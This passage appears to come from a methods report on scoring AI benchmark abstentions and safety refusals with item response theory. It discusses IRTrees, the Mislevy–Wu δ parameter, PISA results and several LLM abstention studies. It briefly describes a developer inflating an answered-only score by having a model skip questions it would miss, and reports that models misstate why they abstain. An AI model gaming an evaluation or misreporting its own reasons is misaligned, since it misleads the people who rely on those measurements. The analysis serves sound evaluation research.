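### Choosing the order of the nodes

A filter that screens the incoming prompt belongs at the first node, because it acts before the model reads the question. A filter that checks the reply acts later, and in LatchBio's runs outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Late blocks need their own code and a later node. If the evaluator puts them at the first node, the tree treats the blocked questions as ones the model never read.

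Abstention is harder to place in the tree. An AI model might abstain immediately because it lacks the information, or it might work through the problem first and then abstain because it has low confidence in its result. In the second case, the tree should have a node for whether the attempt was correct, followed by a node for whether the model reports its result. When the model abstains, the evaluator can't observe whether the attempt was correct. Both a correct and an incorrect attempt could end in abstention, so two paths would lead to the same recorded response, but the pseudo-item coding requires a single path to each response.

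The order affects the conclusions an evaluator draws from the tree. In the 200-question example, suppose that the model decides whether it knows the answer before it considers policy. It then abstains on 24 of 160 questions (15 percent) and declines 16 of the remaining 136 (11.8 percent). The overall score is unchanged:

0.8 × 0.85 × 0.882 × 0.75 = 0.45

The rates change only slightly here, but with more refusals the order can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose models E and F each receive 100 questions that passed the filter.

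| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Declined on policy | 60 | 0 |
| Abstained | 16 | 30 |
| Answered | 24 | 70 |
| Abstention rate if policy comes first | 40% | 30% |
| Abstention rate if abstention comes first | 16% | 30% |

E seems to have a stronger tendency than F to abstain for lack of knowledge if the tree puts the policy decision first, and a weaker one if it puts abstention first. The correlation between this tendency and ability across many AI models could also change sign depending on the order.

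Swapping the policy and abstention nodes doesn't change the data at the correctness node, because the same 120 answers reach it in either order. The swap can therefore change the ability estimate only through the correlations between ability and the other traits. An evaluator who only wants to estimate ability has less reason to worry about the order than one who wants to describe how a model refuses.

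Comparing fit may not reveal a wrong order. If the rates at the nodes can take any value, both orders fit equally well because both reproduce the counts of 16, 24 and 120 exactly. The fits differ only once the analyst adds restrictions, such as a Rasch equation at each node. Tutz notes that reversing the order of the categories in a sequential model produces a different model, and the same is true of swapping two nodes. The analyst can compare such trees with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. But one order may score better only because its equations happen to suit the data, for instance when some items separate AI models more sharply than the Rasch model allows.

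In the Dutch study, the tree with separate traits had an AIC almost 60,000 points better than the version with one trait. This result is no evidence that children decide whether to skip first, because all of the trees that Johansson and colleagues compared put skipping first. They acknowledge that children may not decide in this sequence, and suggest race models as an alternative, in which two or more processes run in parallel and the first to gather enough evidence determines the response.

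Timing is better evidence. The children had 20 seconds per problem, and most skips came in the first five, which suggests that many skipped without a serious attempt. An evaluator could use an AI model's log in the same way, coding immediate abstentions separately from those that follow a page of working and placing the two at different nodes. Hidden reasoning complicates this, because a model that abstains in its first visible sentence may already have tried to solve the problem.

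### A simulation of detecting the missing-data mechanism

Soğuksu (2024), in *The Efficacy of the IRTree Framework for Detecting Missing Data Mechanisms*, tested whether a two-node tree can identify why answers are missing. The simulated tests had 20 or 40 items and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 test-takers, with 5, 10, 30 or 50 percent of the answers deleted under one of three rules. Soğuksu ran each combination 100 times, using the 2PL model for both nodes. The study examined the correlation between ability and the tendency to omit items and, following earlier research, treated one stronger than 0.4 as a sign of nonignorable missingness.

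| Mechanism | Rule for deleting 10 percent of answers | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | At random | 0.0 |
| MAR | 15, 10 and 5 percent from the lowest, middle and highest thirds on a covariate that correlates 0.3 with test scores | Up to −0.3 |
| MNAR | 15, 10 and 5 percent from the lowest, middle and highest thirds by ability | Up to −0.8 |

Soğuksu concludes that the tree accurately identifies all three mechanisms, but recommends it only when at least 10 percent of responses are missing. With 5 percent missing, the correlation under the MNAR rule was close to zero, probably because a test-taker who omits 5 percent of 20 items leaves only one blank, which is too little to measure a tendency. The four-node tree could have the same problem because it divides the non-answers among three nodes. In the worked example, 40 percent of the questions have no answer, but policy refusals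 make up only 8 percent.

The design also made the mechanisms easy to tell apart. If ability is normally distributed, sorting people into thirds gives groups that correlate at 0.89 with ability, so −0.8 is near the limit of what the MNAR rule could produce. For the MAR rule, the limit is about 0.3 × 0.89, or 0.27, because the covariate is only weakly related to test scores. The 0.4 threshold separates these two cases, but it would not work if the covariate were strongly related to ability. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit for the MAR rule would be about 0.71, and Soğuksu's test would probably classify the data as nonignorable, although an analyst who recorded the covariate could still treat them as MAR.

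The method therefore measures how strongly omission is related to ability, but not whether a recorded variable explains the relation. For AI models, the provider's filter could be such a variable. If only the most capable models have a strict filter, refusals and ability will be strongly correlated, even if the filter blocks questions by topic alone.

The results are also averages over 100 simulated datasets, so they do not show how often the method would classify a single dataset correctly. The smallest sample had 500 test-takers, far more than the number of AI models in most benchmark studies. With 100 independent AI models and an estimated correlation of −0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to −0.11, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

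None of the three rules deleted answers based on whether they were correct. In one of Pohl and Becker's conditions where omission did depend on correctness, the correlation was 0.09, so the omissions would have counted as ignorable under the 0.4 threshold even though dropping them biased the ability estimates.

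## When refusal depends on the answer that was withheld

The joint model and the two-node tree both assume latent ignorability, meaning that whether an AI model answers a question is unrelated to whether its answer would be right, once its ability and willingness are accounted for. This assumption fails when an AI model works through a problem, notices that its result makes no sense and then abstains. The Mislevy–Wu model, named after the psychometricians who studied time limits and omissions in 1996, relaxes it by adding one parameter, δ.

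### The dependence parameter

The model keeps the 2PL for correctness. In the equation for answering, it includes the answer itself:

P(R = 1 | X, ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − β + δX)))

Here X is 1 if the answer that the AI model gives, or would have given, is right and 0 if it is wrong. The new term adds δ to the log-odds of answering when X is 1 and is zero otherwise, so δ is the log odds ratio of answering when the answer would be right versus wrong. Robitzsch subtracts this term, so an estimate of −2 in his paper corresponds to δ = 2 here.

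In the toxin question example from the joint model, the AI model has a 73 percent chance of being right (θ = 1, ξ = 0, a = 1, b = 0, β = 1). With δ = 2, it answers 73 percent of the time when it would be right and 27 percent of the time when it would be wrong. As a result, 88 percent of the answers it gives are correct, and 50 percent of the answers it withholds would be correct. With δ = 0, the share is 73 percent for both given and withheld answers.

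Two familiar treatments are special cases. Setting δ = 0 gives latent ignorability and the joint model. As δ grows, the AI model becomes certain to answer whenever it would be right, so it refuses only questions it would have got wrong. Scoring refusals as wrong is therefore the limit of very large δ. Robitzsch uses δ = 10 for this limit, which multiplies the odds of answering by about 22,000. On the PISA scale, where students' scores have a standard deviation of 100, his country averages with δ = 10 differed by only 0.3 points on average from those he got by counting omissions as wrong.

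A negative δ means that the AI model is more likely to withhold a right answer than a wrong one.

### A sensitivity curve

Suppose an AI model answers 70 of 100 similar questions and gets 80 percent of those right. That is 56 right and 14 wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. Since δ is a log odds ratio, the odds of being right on the refused questions are 4 / e^δ, and the share of them that the model would get right is:

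u = 4 / (4 + e^δ)

Its full-set accuracy is then 0.56 + 0.30 × u. For any other accuracy c on the answered questions, the share is c / (c + (1 − c)e^δ).

| δ | Refused questions it would get right | Full-set accuracy | Answers when it would be right | Answers when it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 92% | 0.83 | 67% | 85% |
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.74 | 76% | 54% |
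| 2 | 35% | 0.67 | 84% | 42% |
| ∞ | 0% | 0.56 | 100% | 32% |

The curve is lopsided because the model does well on the questions it answers. Its accuracy would be 0.86 if it got every refused question right, 6 points above the value for δ = 0, and 24 points below that value if it got them all wrong.

A limit on δ can also replace the arbitrary 20-point limit used earlier to narrow the worst-case bounds. Suppose δ is between −1 and 1 for the tasks on which a fallback helped in Vals AI's results for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's own accuracy would then be between 26 and 60 percent on SRE Bench and between 85 and 87 percent on Terminal-Bench.

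### Why the observed answers cannot choose a value

All five rows of the table predict the same 56 right answers, 14 wrong answers and 30 refusals. Each row gives values for three unknowns: the full-set accuracy and the two rates of answering in the last columns. The three counts must add up to 100, so the data supply only two independent numbers, and asking more questions of the same kind would not add a third.

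Psychometricians can nevertheless estimate δ from a large table of test results, because the Mislevy–Wu model also assumes the shape of its curves. If δ is infinite, the share of all students who answer an item correctly must follow the 2PL's S-shaped curve as ability increases. If δ is zero, the share correct among only those who answer must follow that curve. When omissions become rarer with ability, the two shares generally can't both have exactly that shape, so one value of δ fits the data better than another.

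This evidence is indirect, since a different δ could fit better with a slightly different curve for correctness. Robitzsch accepts that almost all IRT models of large assessments are probably misspecified and argues that fit should play only a minor role in choosing between them. More direct evidence requires obtaining some of the withheld answers, for example by forcing the AI model to answer.

### The case for scoring omissions as wrong

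Researchers in educational testing disagree about which end of this range is closer to the truth. Robitzsch defends the old practice of scoring omissions as wrong. He objects that the simulations used as evidence against it, such as those in which omission depended only on chance or willingness, delete answers regardless of whether they are right. He finds that implausible for real students, who often skip an item because they can't do it.

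His simulation also covers the values between the two extremes described earlier. The table gives the bias in average ability, in standard deviations, when 30 percent of answers are missing.

| True δ | Omissions scored as wrong | Joint model (δ = 0) | Mislevy–Wu model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.22 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| 3 | −0.16 | +0.24 | +0.01 |
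| 10 | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.05 |

At δ = 2, the two standard treatments have errors of about the same size in opposite directions. The Mislevy–Wu model does well throughout, but this is the most favourable test possible for it because it generated the data. When the true δ is zero, its extra parameter raises its typical error to 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the joint model. With a tenth of the simulation's 1,500 test-takers, as in many AI benchmark studies, errors of this kind would be about three times as large.

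Robitzsch then fitted the models to the PISA 2018 mathematics answers of 167,092 students in 45 countries. Students had to write their own answers to 43 of the 70 items (constructed response), and the other 27 were multiple choice. On average, students left 12.3 percent of the constructed-response items blank, compared with 2.3 percent of the multiple-choice items.

He compared fit using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which, like the AIC, penalises extra parameters. The model that scored omissions as wrong fitted better than the joint model in 35 of the 45 countries. But the Mislevy–Wu model fitted better than both in 44 countries, and in 39 of those the best-fitting version had a separate δ for each item format. The median δ across countries was 2.61 for constructed response and 0.48 for multiple choice.

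Among comparable students who get half of their attempted answers right, about 7 percent of the omitted answers would have been right on the typical constructed-response item, as implied by δ = 2.61, and 38 percent on the typical multiple-choice item, as implied by δ = 0.48. Scoring a blank as wrong is therefore nearly correct for the first type of item but very inaccurate for the second.

The estimates also varied greatly between countries. They ranged from 1.23 in Albania to 9.99 in Slovenia, which is effectively infinite, for constructed response, and from −1.20 in Portugal to 2.76 in Malaysia for multiple choice, where seven countries had negative estimates. Some of this variation is probably noise, since so few multiple-choice answers were missing.

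The choice of treatment moved some countries by several points. The average standard error of a country's score was 2.2 points.

| Country | Missing answers | Scored as wrong | Joint model | Mislevy–Wu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 500.7 | 505.1 |
| Italy | 12.4% | 490.4 | 494.4 | 490.1 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.1 | 497.9 |
| Malaysia | 1.2% | 435.8 | 424.6 | 431.5 |

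Malaysian students answered almost every question, yet their score falls by 11 points under the joint model. The scale keeps the average over all students at 500, so when omissions stop counting against other countries, the score of a country with few omissions tends to fall. The same would happen on an AI leaderboard to a model that answers every question. Sweden's result differs because nearly half of its missing answers were not-reached items, which may reflect slow work more than lack of knowledge.

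The treatment of omitted answers can reverse the order of two countries. Robitzsch (2023), in *Nonignorable Consequences of (Partially) Ignoring Missing Item Responses*, compared four countries in PIRLS 2011, an international reading test for primary school pupils, with Austria fixed at 500. When he scored omissions as wrong, the Netherlands had 540.3 points and Germany 537.5. When he ignored them, the Netherlands had 523.4 and Germany 534.2. A model with a second trait for willingness to answer gave nearly the same results as ignoring omissions (524.8 and 534.9), so adding that trait did little to settle which country's pupils read better.

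His last argument is that if omissions aren't penalized, a country can raise its score by telling students to skip whatever they don't know. The δ = 2 row of the sensitivity table shows how much an AI developer could gain in the same way. The AI model would get 67 percent right if it answered every question, but its answered-only score is 80 percent, and the joint model would do little to correct the difference.

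### The case for modelling omissions

The opposing view is that a test score should measure what people know, separately from how they behave in a test. In *Reframing Rankings in Educational Assessments* (2021), which Robitzsch quotes at length, Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier argue that current reporting mixes the two to different degrees for different test-takers, making comparisons between countries unfair. They propose separating ability from working speed and from willingness to answer. Rose, von Davier and Xu made a similar case for the joint model in 2010.

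A multiple-choice test illustrates their concern. Two students each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets about 10 right, for a score of about 70. The other leaves them blank and scores 60. Scoring blanks as wrong gives the guesser about 10 extra points for a difference in temperament.

Giving each blank a quarter of a point, as NAEP does, also brings the cautious student to 70, so this example does not require the joint model. When Robitzsch gave partial credit of this kind for multiple-choice items in PISA, country means changed by an average of 0.7 points compared with scoring omissions as wrong.

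The PISA results give some support to advocates of modelling. Adding δ reduced the median correlation between ability and willingness only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.43, and large differences in willingness remained. Students therefore seem to differ in their general readiness to answer, beyond what they know about each item. The fit comparison may also have put the joint model at some disadvantage, because that model had to describe omitted and not-reached items of both formats with a single willingness trait. A student might readily tick a box but dislike writing out an explanation, in which case some of the improvement from adding δ could come from making up for a missing second trait.

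Even so, the evidence counts against latent ignorability as a default. The joint model is unbiased when δ is zero, and for constructed-response items the estimates were far from zero in every country. But the same analysis also rejects scoring every missing response as wrong in 44 of 45 countries. Which error is smaller depends mainly on the item format, so evaluators have more reason to score abstentions as wrong on a benchmark with open-ended answers than on one with four options.

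Robitzsch warns that his findings may apply only to tests with low stakes for the student, such as PISA. Testing an AI model differs from that setting even more than a high-stakes student test does, so evaluators can't assume his values of δ apply.

### Abstention and the Refusal Index

When an AI model abstains because it is unsure, δ should be positive, provided its confidence has some relation to the truth. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related quantity in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong. It equals 1 if the first probability always rises with the second, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

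They estimated the relationship between refusal and correctness from two runs. In the first, the model could decline to answer, and in the second, it had to answer the questions it had declined. This gives a two-by-two table of refused or answered against right or wrong. They assumed that two correlated, normally distributed variables underlie the table, found the correlation that best fits the four counts, and converted it to a rank correlation.

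On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the index was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The figure for Gemma 3 12B is doubtful because its printed confidence interval does not contain the estimate.

The published refusal rates, accuracies and index values are enough to work out an approximate log odds ratio for each model:

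| Model | Refusal Index | Refused | Right when it answered | Right on refused questions (approximate) | Log odds ratio (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.52 | 93% | 37% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 85% | 58% | 20% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 6% | 36% | 16% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.12 | 41% | 14% | 10% | 0.4 |

Scoring these refusals as wrong would understate what the models know, since they would get some of the refused questions right. Claude Sonnet 4, which answered only 15 percent of the questions, would score 9 percent, although its accuracy on the full set is about 25 percent. Its score on only the questions it answered is 58 percent, which overstates its full-set accuracy by much more.

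The log odds ratios in the last column pool easy and hard questions, so they are not quite the δ of the Mislevy–Wu model. Suppose a model would get 80 percent of 50 easy questions and 20 percent of 50 hard ones right if it answered them all, but it refuses 10 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones. Refusals are random within each group, so δ is zero. Yet the model is right on 40 of the 65 questions it answers and would be right on only 10 of the 35 it refuses, which gives a pooled log odds ratio of 1.4. The joint model can handle this case without δ, because a hard question can have both a high b and a high β. A positive Refusal Index therefore shows that dropping refusals inflates the score, but latent ignorability may still hold.

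Pan and colleagues also changed how cautious the models were, using four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The index varied much less across prompts than standard scores did. Its standard deviation averaged 9 percent of its mean over five models, compared with 19 percent for the answered-only score and 39 percent for the refusal rate. In the terms of the Mislevy–Wu model, the prompts mostly changed willingness to answer rather than how much refusal depended on correctness. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, as its index had a standard deviation of 23 percent of the mean.

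The index depends more on the type of question. On two tests where the supplied text contradicted itself or left out the answer, the index averaged 0.24 and 0.32 over five models, compared with 0.48 for questions drawn from Wikipedia. An estimate from one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

A study has to separate confidence from difficulty to find out whether models abstain because of what they know about the particular question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as four-option multiple choice. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

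The models first answered without any option to abstain, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The researchers predicted abstention with an equation much like the one for δ:

log-odds of abstaining = β0 + βC × confidence + βD × difficulty

Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations tested, which included the question's topic and wording, and how easily a search could find relevant text.

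They also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence (0.64 on average) and 25 with low confidence (0.29). They used the difference between its average internal activations on the two groups as a direction to add to or subtract from its activations on 500 other questions. Adding the direction made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

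This is stronger evidence for a positive δ than the Refusal Index alone, because it shows that confidence affects abstention beyond the effect of question difficulty. But confidence is only a stand-in for correctness, and a model that is confidently wrong will still answer. The measure of difficulty came from GPT-4o, so for the other three models some of the apparent effect of confidence could come from questions that are hard for them in particular. The prompt also told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which may have made them rely on confidence more than they would on an ordinary benchmark.

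### Abstention on Arctic science questions

A third study found a much weaker link between abstention and the right answer. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from published Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They put each question to eight recent models three times with the correct answer among the options and three times with a wrong answer in its place, collecting 9,312 responses.

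With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0.0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0 percent for ChatGPT Astra. The two Gemini models abstained on about 6 percent of questions, and the three Claude models on 36 to 49 percent. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

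For ChatGPT Astra, the change from 63.0 to 74.1 percent means that having the correct answer available raised the log-odds of answering by about 0.5. This is low compared with the values above 1 for most models in the SimpleQA table. But it is not a direct estimate of δ, because removing the correct option should make no difference on questions the model doesn't know the answer to, and including these questions lowers the average effect. Wilcox and colleagues class all abstentions with the correct answer present as false abstentions, but many of them may have been on questions the model would have got wrong.

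The study shows that most of the difference in abstention between these models comes from their general caution. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has a large δ.

### Refusals of hazardous questions

None of these three studies measured δ for refusals on safety grounds, and Pan and colleagues warn that their index may not apply to such refusals. There are reasons to expect δ to be lower for them than for abstention, and possibly negative.

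A model has a negative δ only if, among questions of the same topic and difficulty, it is more likely to refuse those it would get right than those it would get wrong. A model can therefore refuse hazardous questions it could answer without having a negative δ. In the sensitivity table, for example, the model would get 80 percent of the refused questions right at δ = 0.

Refusal could depend on the withheld answer when recognising a hazard takes the same knowledge as solving the task. In LatchBio's tests, Grok 4.6 detected a viral genome that the task had split into fragments. If a model detects such a virus in some runs and misses it in others, it refuses in the runs where it understands the data best. A filter that reads replies could have a similar effect, because a correct and detailed answer about a toxin looks more dangerous than a confused one. For a filter that screens only the question,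 δ should be near zero once the analyst accounts for topic and wording.

δ could also be positive. A developer may have removed hazardous material from the training data, and a model that lacks this knowledge may be more likely to decline. The sign is a guess without the withheld answers, so a range such as −1 to 1 represents the uncertainty better than a single value.

If a benchmark produces both abstentions and policy refusals, each needs its own δ, as the two item formats did in PISA. Suppose the 30 refusals in the sensitivity table consist of 15 abstentions with δ = 2 and 15 policy refusals with δ = −1. The model would get about 5 of the abstained items and 14 of the policy-refused items right, so its full-set accuracy would be 75 percent. A single δ of about 0.8 gives the same total, but it would be wrong for another model with more abstentions and fewer policy refusals.

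## Obtaining the withheld answers

Evaluators of AI models can often collect withheld answers afterwards, which psychometricians can rarely do with students. The evaluator can ask the question again without allowing the model to abstain, or the developer can ask a version of the model with different safeguards. The evaluator can then count how many of the recovered answers are right and use this to estimate δ (how strongly answering depends on whether the answer would be right) instead of assuming a value.

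### From recovered answers to δ

Suppose an AI model answers 140 of 200 questions and abstains on the other 60. The evaluator asks those 60 again in new conversations, tells the model to give its best guess, and marks the guesses. The evaluator also uses results from other AI models to divide the questions into an easy half and a hard half. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Questions | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Withheld, right | Withheld, wrong | Log odds ratio |
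|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Hard | 20 | 30 | 8 | 42 | 1.25 |
| All | 101 | 39 | 15 | 45 | 2.05 |

The last column compares the odds of being right on answered and withheld questions:

log odds ratio = ln[(answered right / answered wrong) / (withheld right / withheld wrong)]

The 2.05 in the bottom row overstates δ because it pools easy and hard questions. A better estimate averages the log odds ratios in the easy and hard rows, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The variance of a log odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, which is 0.60 for the easy row and 0.23 for the hard row. The weighted average is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.4, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.1. Small counts cause most of this uncertainty. For example, the model withheld a wrong answer on only three easy questions,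 and that count contributes more than half of the easy row's variance.

The evaluator doesn't need δ to score this model, which got 116 of the 200 questions right, or 58 percent. Its score is 72 percent on answered questions alone and 50.5 percent if abstentions count as wrong. The estimate of δ is useful for a similar model whose withheld answers are unavailable. The model in the earlier example answered 70 of 100 questions and got 80 percent of those right. With δ = 1.3, its full-set accuracy would be 72 percent, and the confidence interval for δ gives a range of 66 to 77 percent, compared with worst-case bounds of 56 and 86 percent. The narrower range is valid only if δ is the same for both models.

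A random sample of the withheld answers is enough, because the formula uses only the ratio of right to wrong answers among them. Recovering a random 30 instead of all 60 would raise the standard error from about 0.4 to 0.5 without biasing the estimate.

### Best guesses after an abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used forced guesses to test a prompt meant to make models abstain on the questions they would get wrong. The prompt states that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also includes instructions to report a confidence score and follow five principles, such as always telling the truth. A model that maximised its expected points would answer only when it was more than 70 percent sure.

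In the first stage, the model answers or abstains. In the second, it gives a best guess for any question it abstained on. Both stages take place in a single reply, so the model already has the instruction to guess when it abstains.

The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The published rates are enough to work out how often the withheld answers were right:

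| Model | Answered | Right when it answered | Right when it abstained | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 65% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 68% | 22% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 49% | 9.5% | 2.2 |

The withheld answer was correct in about one in five abstentions for the first two models and about one in ten for Llama. (The paper's appendix lists GPT-5 mini's access name as GPT-5.5, so the first row may describe a different model.) Like the pooled ratio in the invented table, these log odds ratios probably overstate δ.

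The share of withheld answers that are right depends heavily on the prompt. When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini only that it could say "I don't know", it answered 29 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of its withheld answers were right. They also removed the payoffs, the confidence score and the principles from their own prompt one at a time. Across all these versions, the share of questions answered ranged from 25 to 76 percent, and the share of withheld answers that were right ranged from about 12 to 36 percent, but the log odds ratio stayed between about 1.7 and 2.2. Pan and colleagues found that their Refusal Index also changed much less between prompts than the refusal rate did.

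The log odds ratio varied more between benchmarks than between prompts. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions, the full prompt gave ratios of about 0.6 for GPT-5 mini, 0.7 for Gemini and 1.2 for Llama. An evaluator therefore has more reason to reuse an estimate of δ with a new prompt than with a new benchmark.

A guess that follows "I don't know" may be worse than the answer the model would have volunteered. This can be checked because the researchers also asked every question without mentioning abstention. The table compares the share of correct answers in that run with the share correct when volunteered answers and forced guesses are combined.

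| Model | Asked directly | Volunteered answers plus forced guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 27% |

The forced guesses seem adequate for the first two models but not for Llama. If Llama's whole shortfall comes from poor guesses, about 16 percent of its withheld answers would have been right, and its log odds ratio would be 1.6 instead of 2.2. So poor guesses make δ look too high. An evaluator can run the same check by asking all the questions again in new conversations, including those the model answered the first time.

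These results may not apply to models that reason at length before abstaining. The researchers set GPT-5 mini to minimal reasoning effort and asked each question only once.

### When an "Unknown" option causes the abstention

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered the withheld answers in a separate run. They gave GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1,000 logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. Each problem appeared once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" added, although the correct answer was always true or false. They did the same with 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, logic and general knowledge.

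| Change to the test | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Unknown" added to true/false problems | Models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points |
| "Unknown" added to four-option questions | Accuracy fell by 1.2 points |
| True, False and Unknown relabelled A, B and C | Abstention changed by at most 6.3 points |
| "Unknown" replaced by a random word, such as "Triangular" | Abstention changed by at most 6.2 points |
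| "Unknown" moved to first or second place | Abstention varied by at most 4.1 points |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | Abstention rose by at most 7.4 points |

The researchers then repeated the true/false problems that the models had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got 66.1 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate ranged from 52.5 percent, for GPT-5.4-nano on one of the two sets of problems, to 83.4 percent.

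Some of these answers were lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and flips a coin for the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right, so a score of 66.1 percent implies that it knew about 32 percent. Ling and colleagues call this a strict lower bound, but that assumes the guesses were no better than coin flips. If 60 percent of the guesses were right, the models knew only 15 percent of the answers.

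In a further test, the models had to attribute their abstentions either to their own inability or to the question having no determinable answer. They chose the second reason between 94.6 and 100 percent of the time, even though every question had an answer and they could get many of them right. A model's stated reason for abstaining is therefore weak evidence of what it can do.

The paper's title describes abstention as partly an artifact of the prompt, and the effect of adding one option supports that. But abstentions are still informative about ability. The models were right on about 91 percent of the true/false problems they answered and 66 percent of those where they withheld an answer, a pooled log odds ratio of about 1.6. They also abstained more on problems that take more steps to solve.

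Models that chose "Unknown" for problems whose answer is true or false may have been making a mistake in logic rather than abstaining. In both sets of logic problems, "Unknown" is the correct answer to some other items, where the premises don't settle the question, and the models chose it for 85.1 percent of those items. Mistakes in logic would explain why the models attributed their choice to the question, and why the option had so little effect on four-option questions, where it is never correct. The random-word results are also consistent with this explanation, since one model wrote that it could not determine the answer from the premises and chose "Cerulean" as a placeholder. On a benchmark where "Unknown" can be correct, the evaluator should mark an incorrect "Unknown" as wrong instead of coding it as an abstention.

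Asking the model again worked better than inferring the withheld answer from its written reasoning, although inference would avoid a second run. Ling and colleagues tried inference with a classifier that judged which conclusion the reasoning supported. Among the abstentions, the classifier found the correct answer in 40.6 percent of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4 percent, which is statistically no better than chance.

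### Comparing versions with different safeguards

Asking the model for its best guess suits abstentions but is less useful for policy refusals and provider blocks, because the model will often decline again and the filter will usually block the repeated question. The developer can instead run the refused items on the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are such a pair. They are the same model, except that Fable 5 has extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives scores for both on several benchmarks. Fable 5's scores include answers from its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8.

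| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon (office and data tasks) | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On the two SWE-bench tests, Fable 5 scores almost the same as Mythos 5 and far above Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 probably completed few of Fable 5's attempts. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 finished 20.9 percent of them, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the two versions did equally well on the other attempts, Mythos 5 must have succeeded about 18 points more often than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together on the attempts that Opus 4.8 finished. An evaluator who used the fallback's success rate for Fable 5 would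 then underestimate Fable 5's own rate on those attempts by about 18 points. But chance could account for much of the gap. If each version made 445 attempts, the number Anthropic gives for Mythos 5, the standard error is about 2.3 points for the 3.7-point gap and about 11 points for the 18-point difference.

The average score of a less restricted version can be used to estimate how many refused questions a model would have answered correctly. On GPQA Diamond, Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, scored 94.1 percent in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 scored 55.56 percent in Vals AI's tests when refusals counted as failures. If Fable 5 would also score 94.1 percent without its extra safeguards, the questions it refused but would have answered correctly make up 38.5 percent of the test. Vals AI's two scores imply that it refused at most 44.4 percent of the questions, so it would have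 answered at least 87 percent of the refused questions correctly. Counting those refusals as wrong answers therefore greatly understates the model's knowledge.

Even so, these averages don't determine the sign of δ. If Fable 5 refused 41 percent of the questions, its accuracy would be 94 percent on both the answered and the refused ones, and the log odds ratio would be zero. The ratio would be positive at a higher refusal rate and negative at a lower one. The scores also come from different evaluators, whose settings may differ enough to change the sign.

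The evaluator could estimate δ from per-question results. Fable 5's record shows which questions it refused, and Mythos 5's answers show which questions the underlying model gets right. Together they supply the four counts in the invented table. The evaluator should use Mythos 5's answers for the questions Fable 5 answered as well as those it refused, so that differences between separate runs don't affect the comparison.

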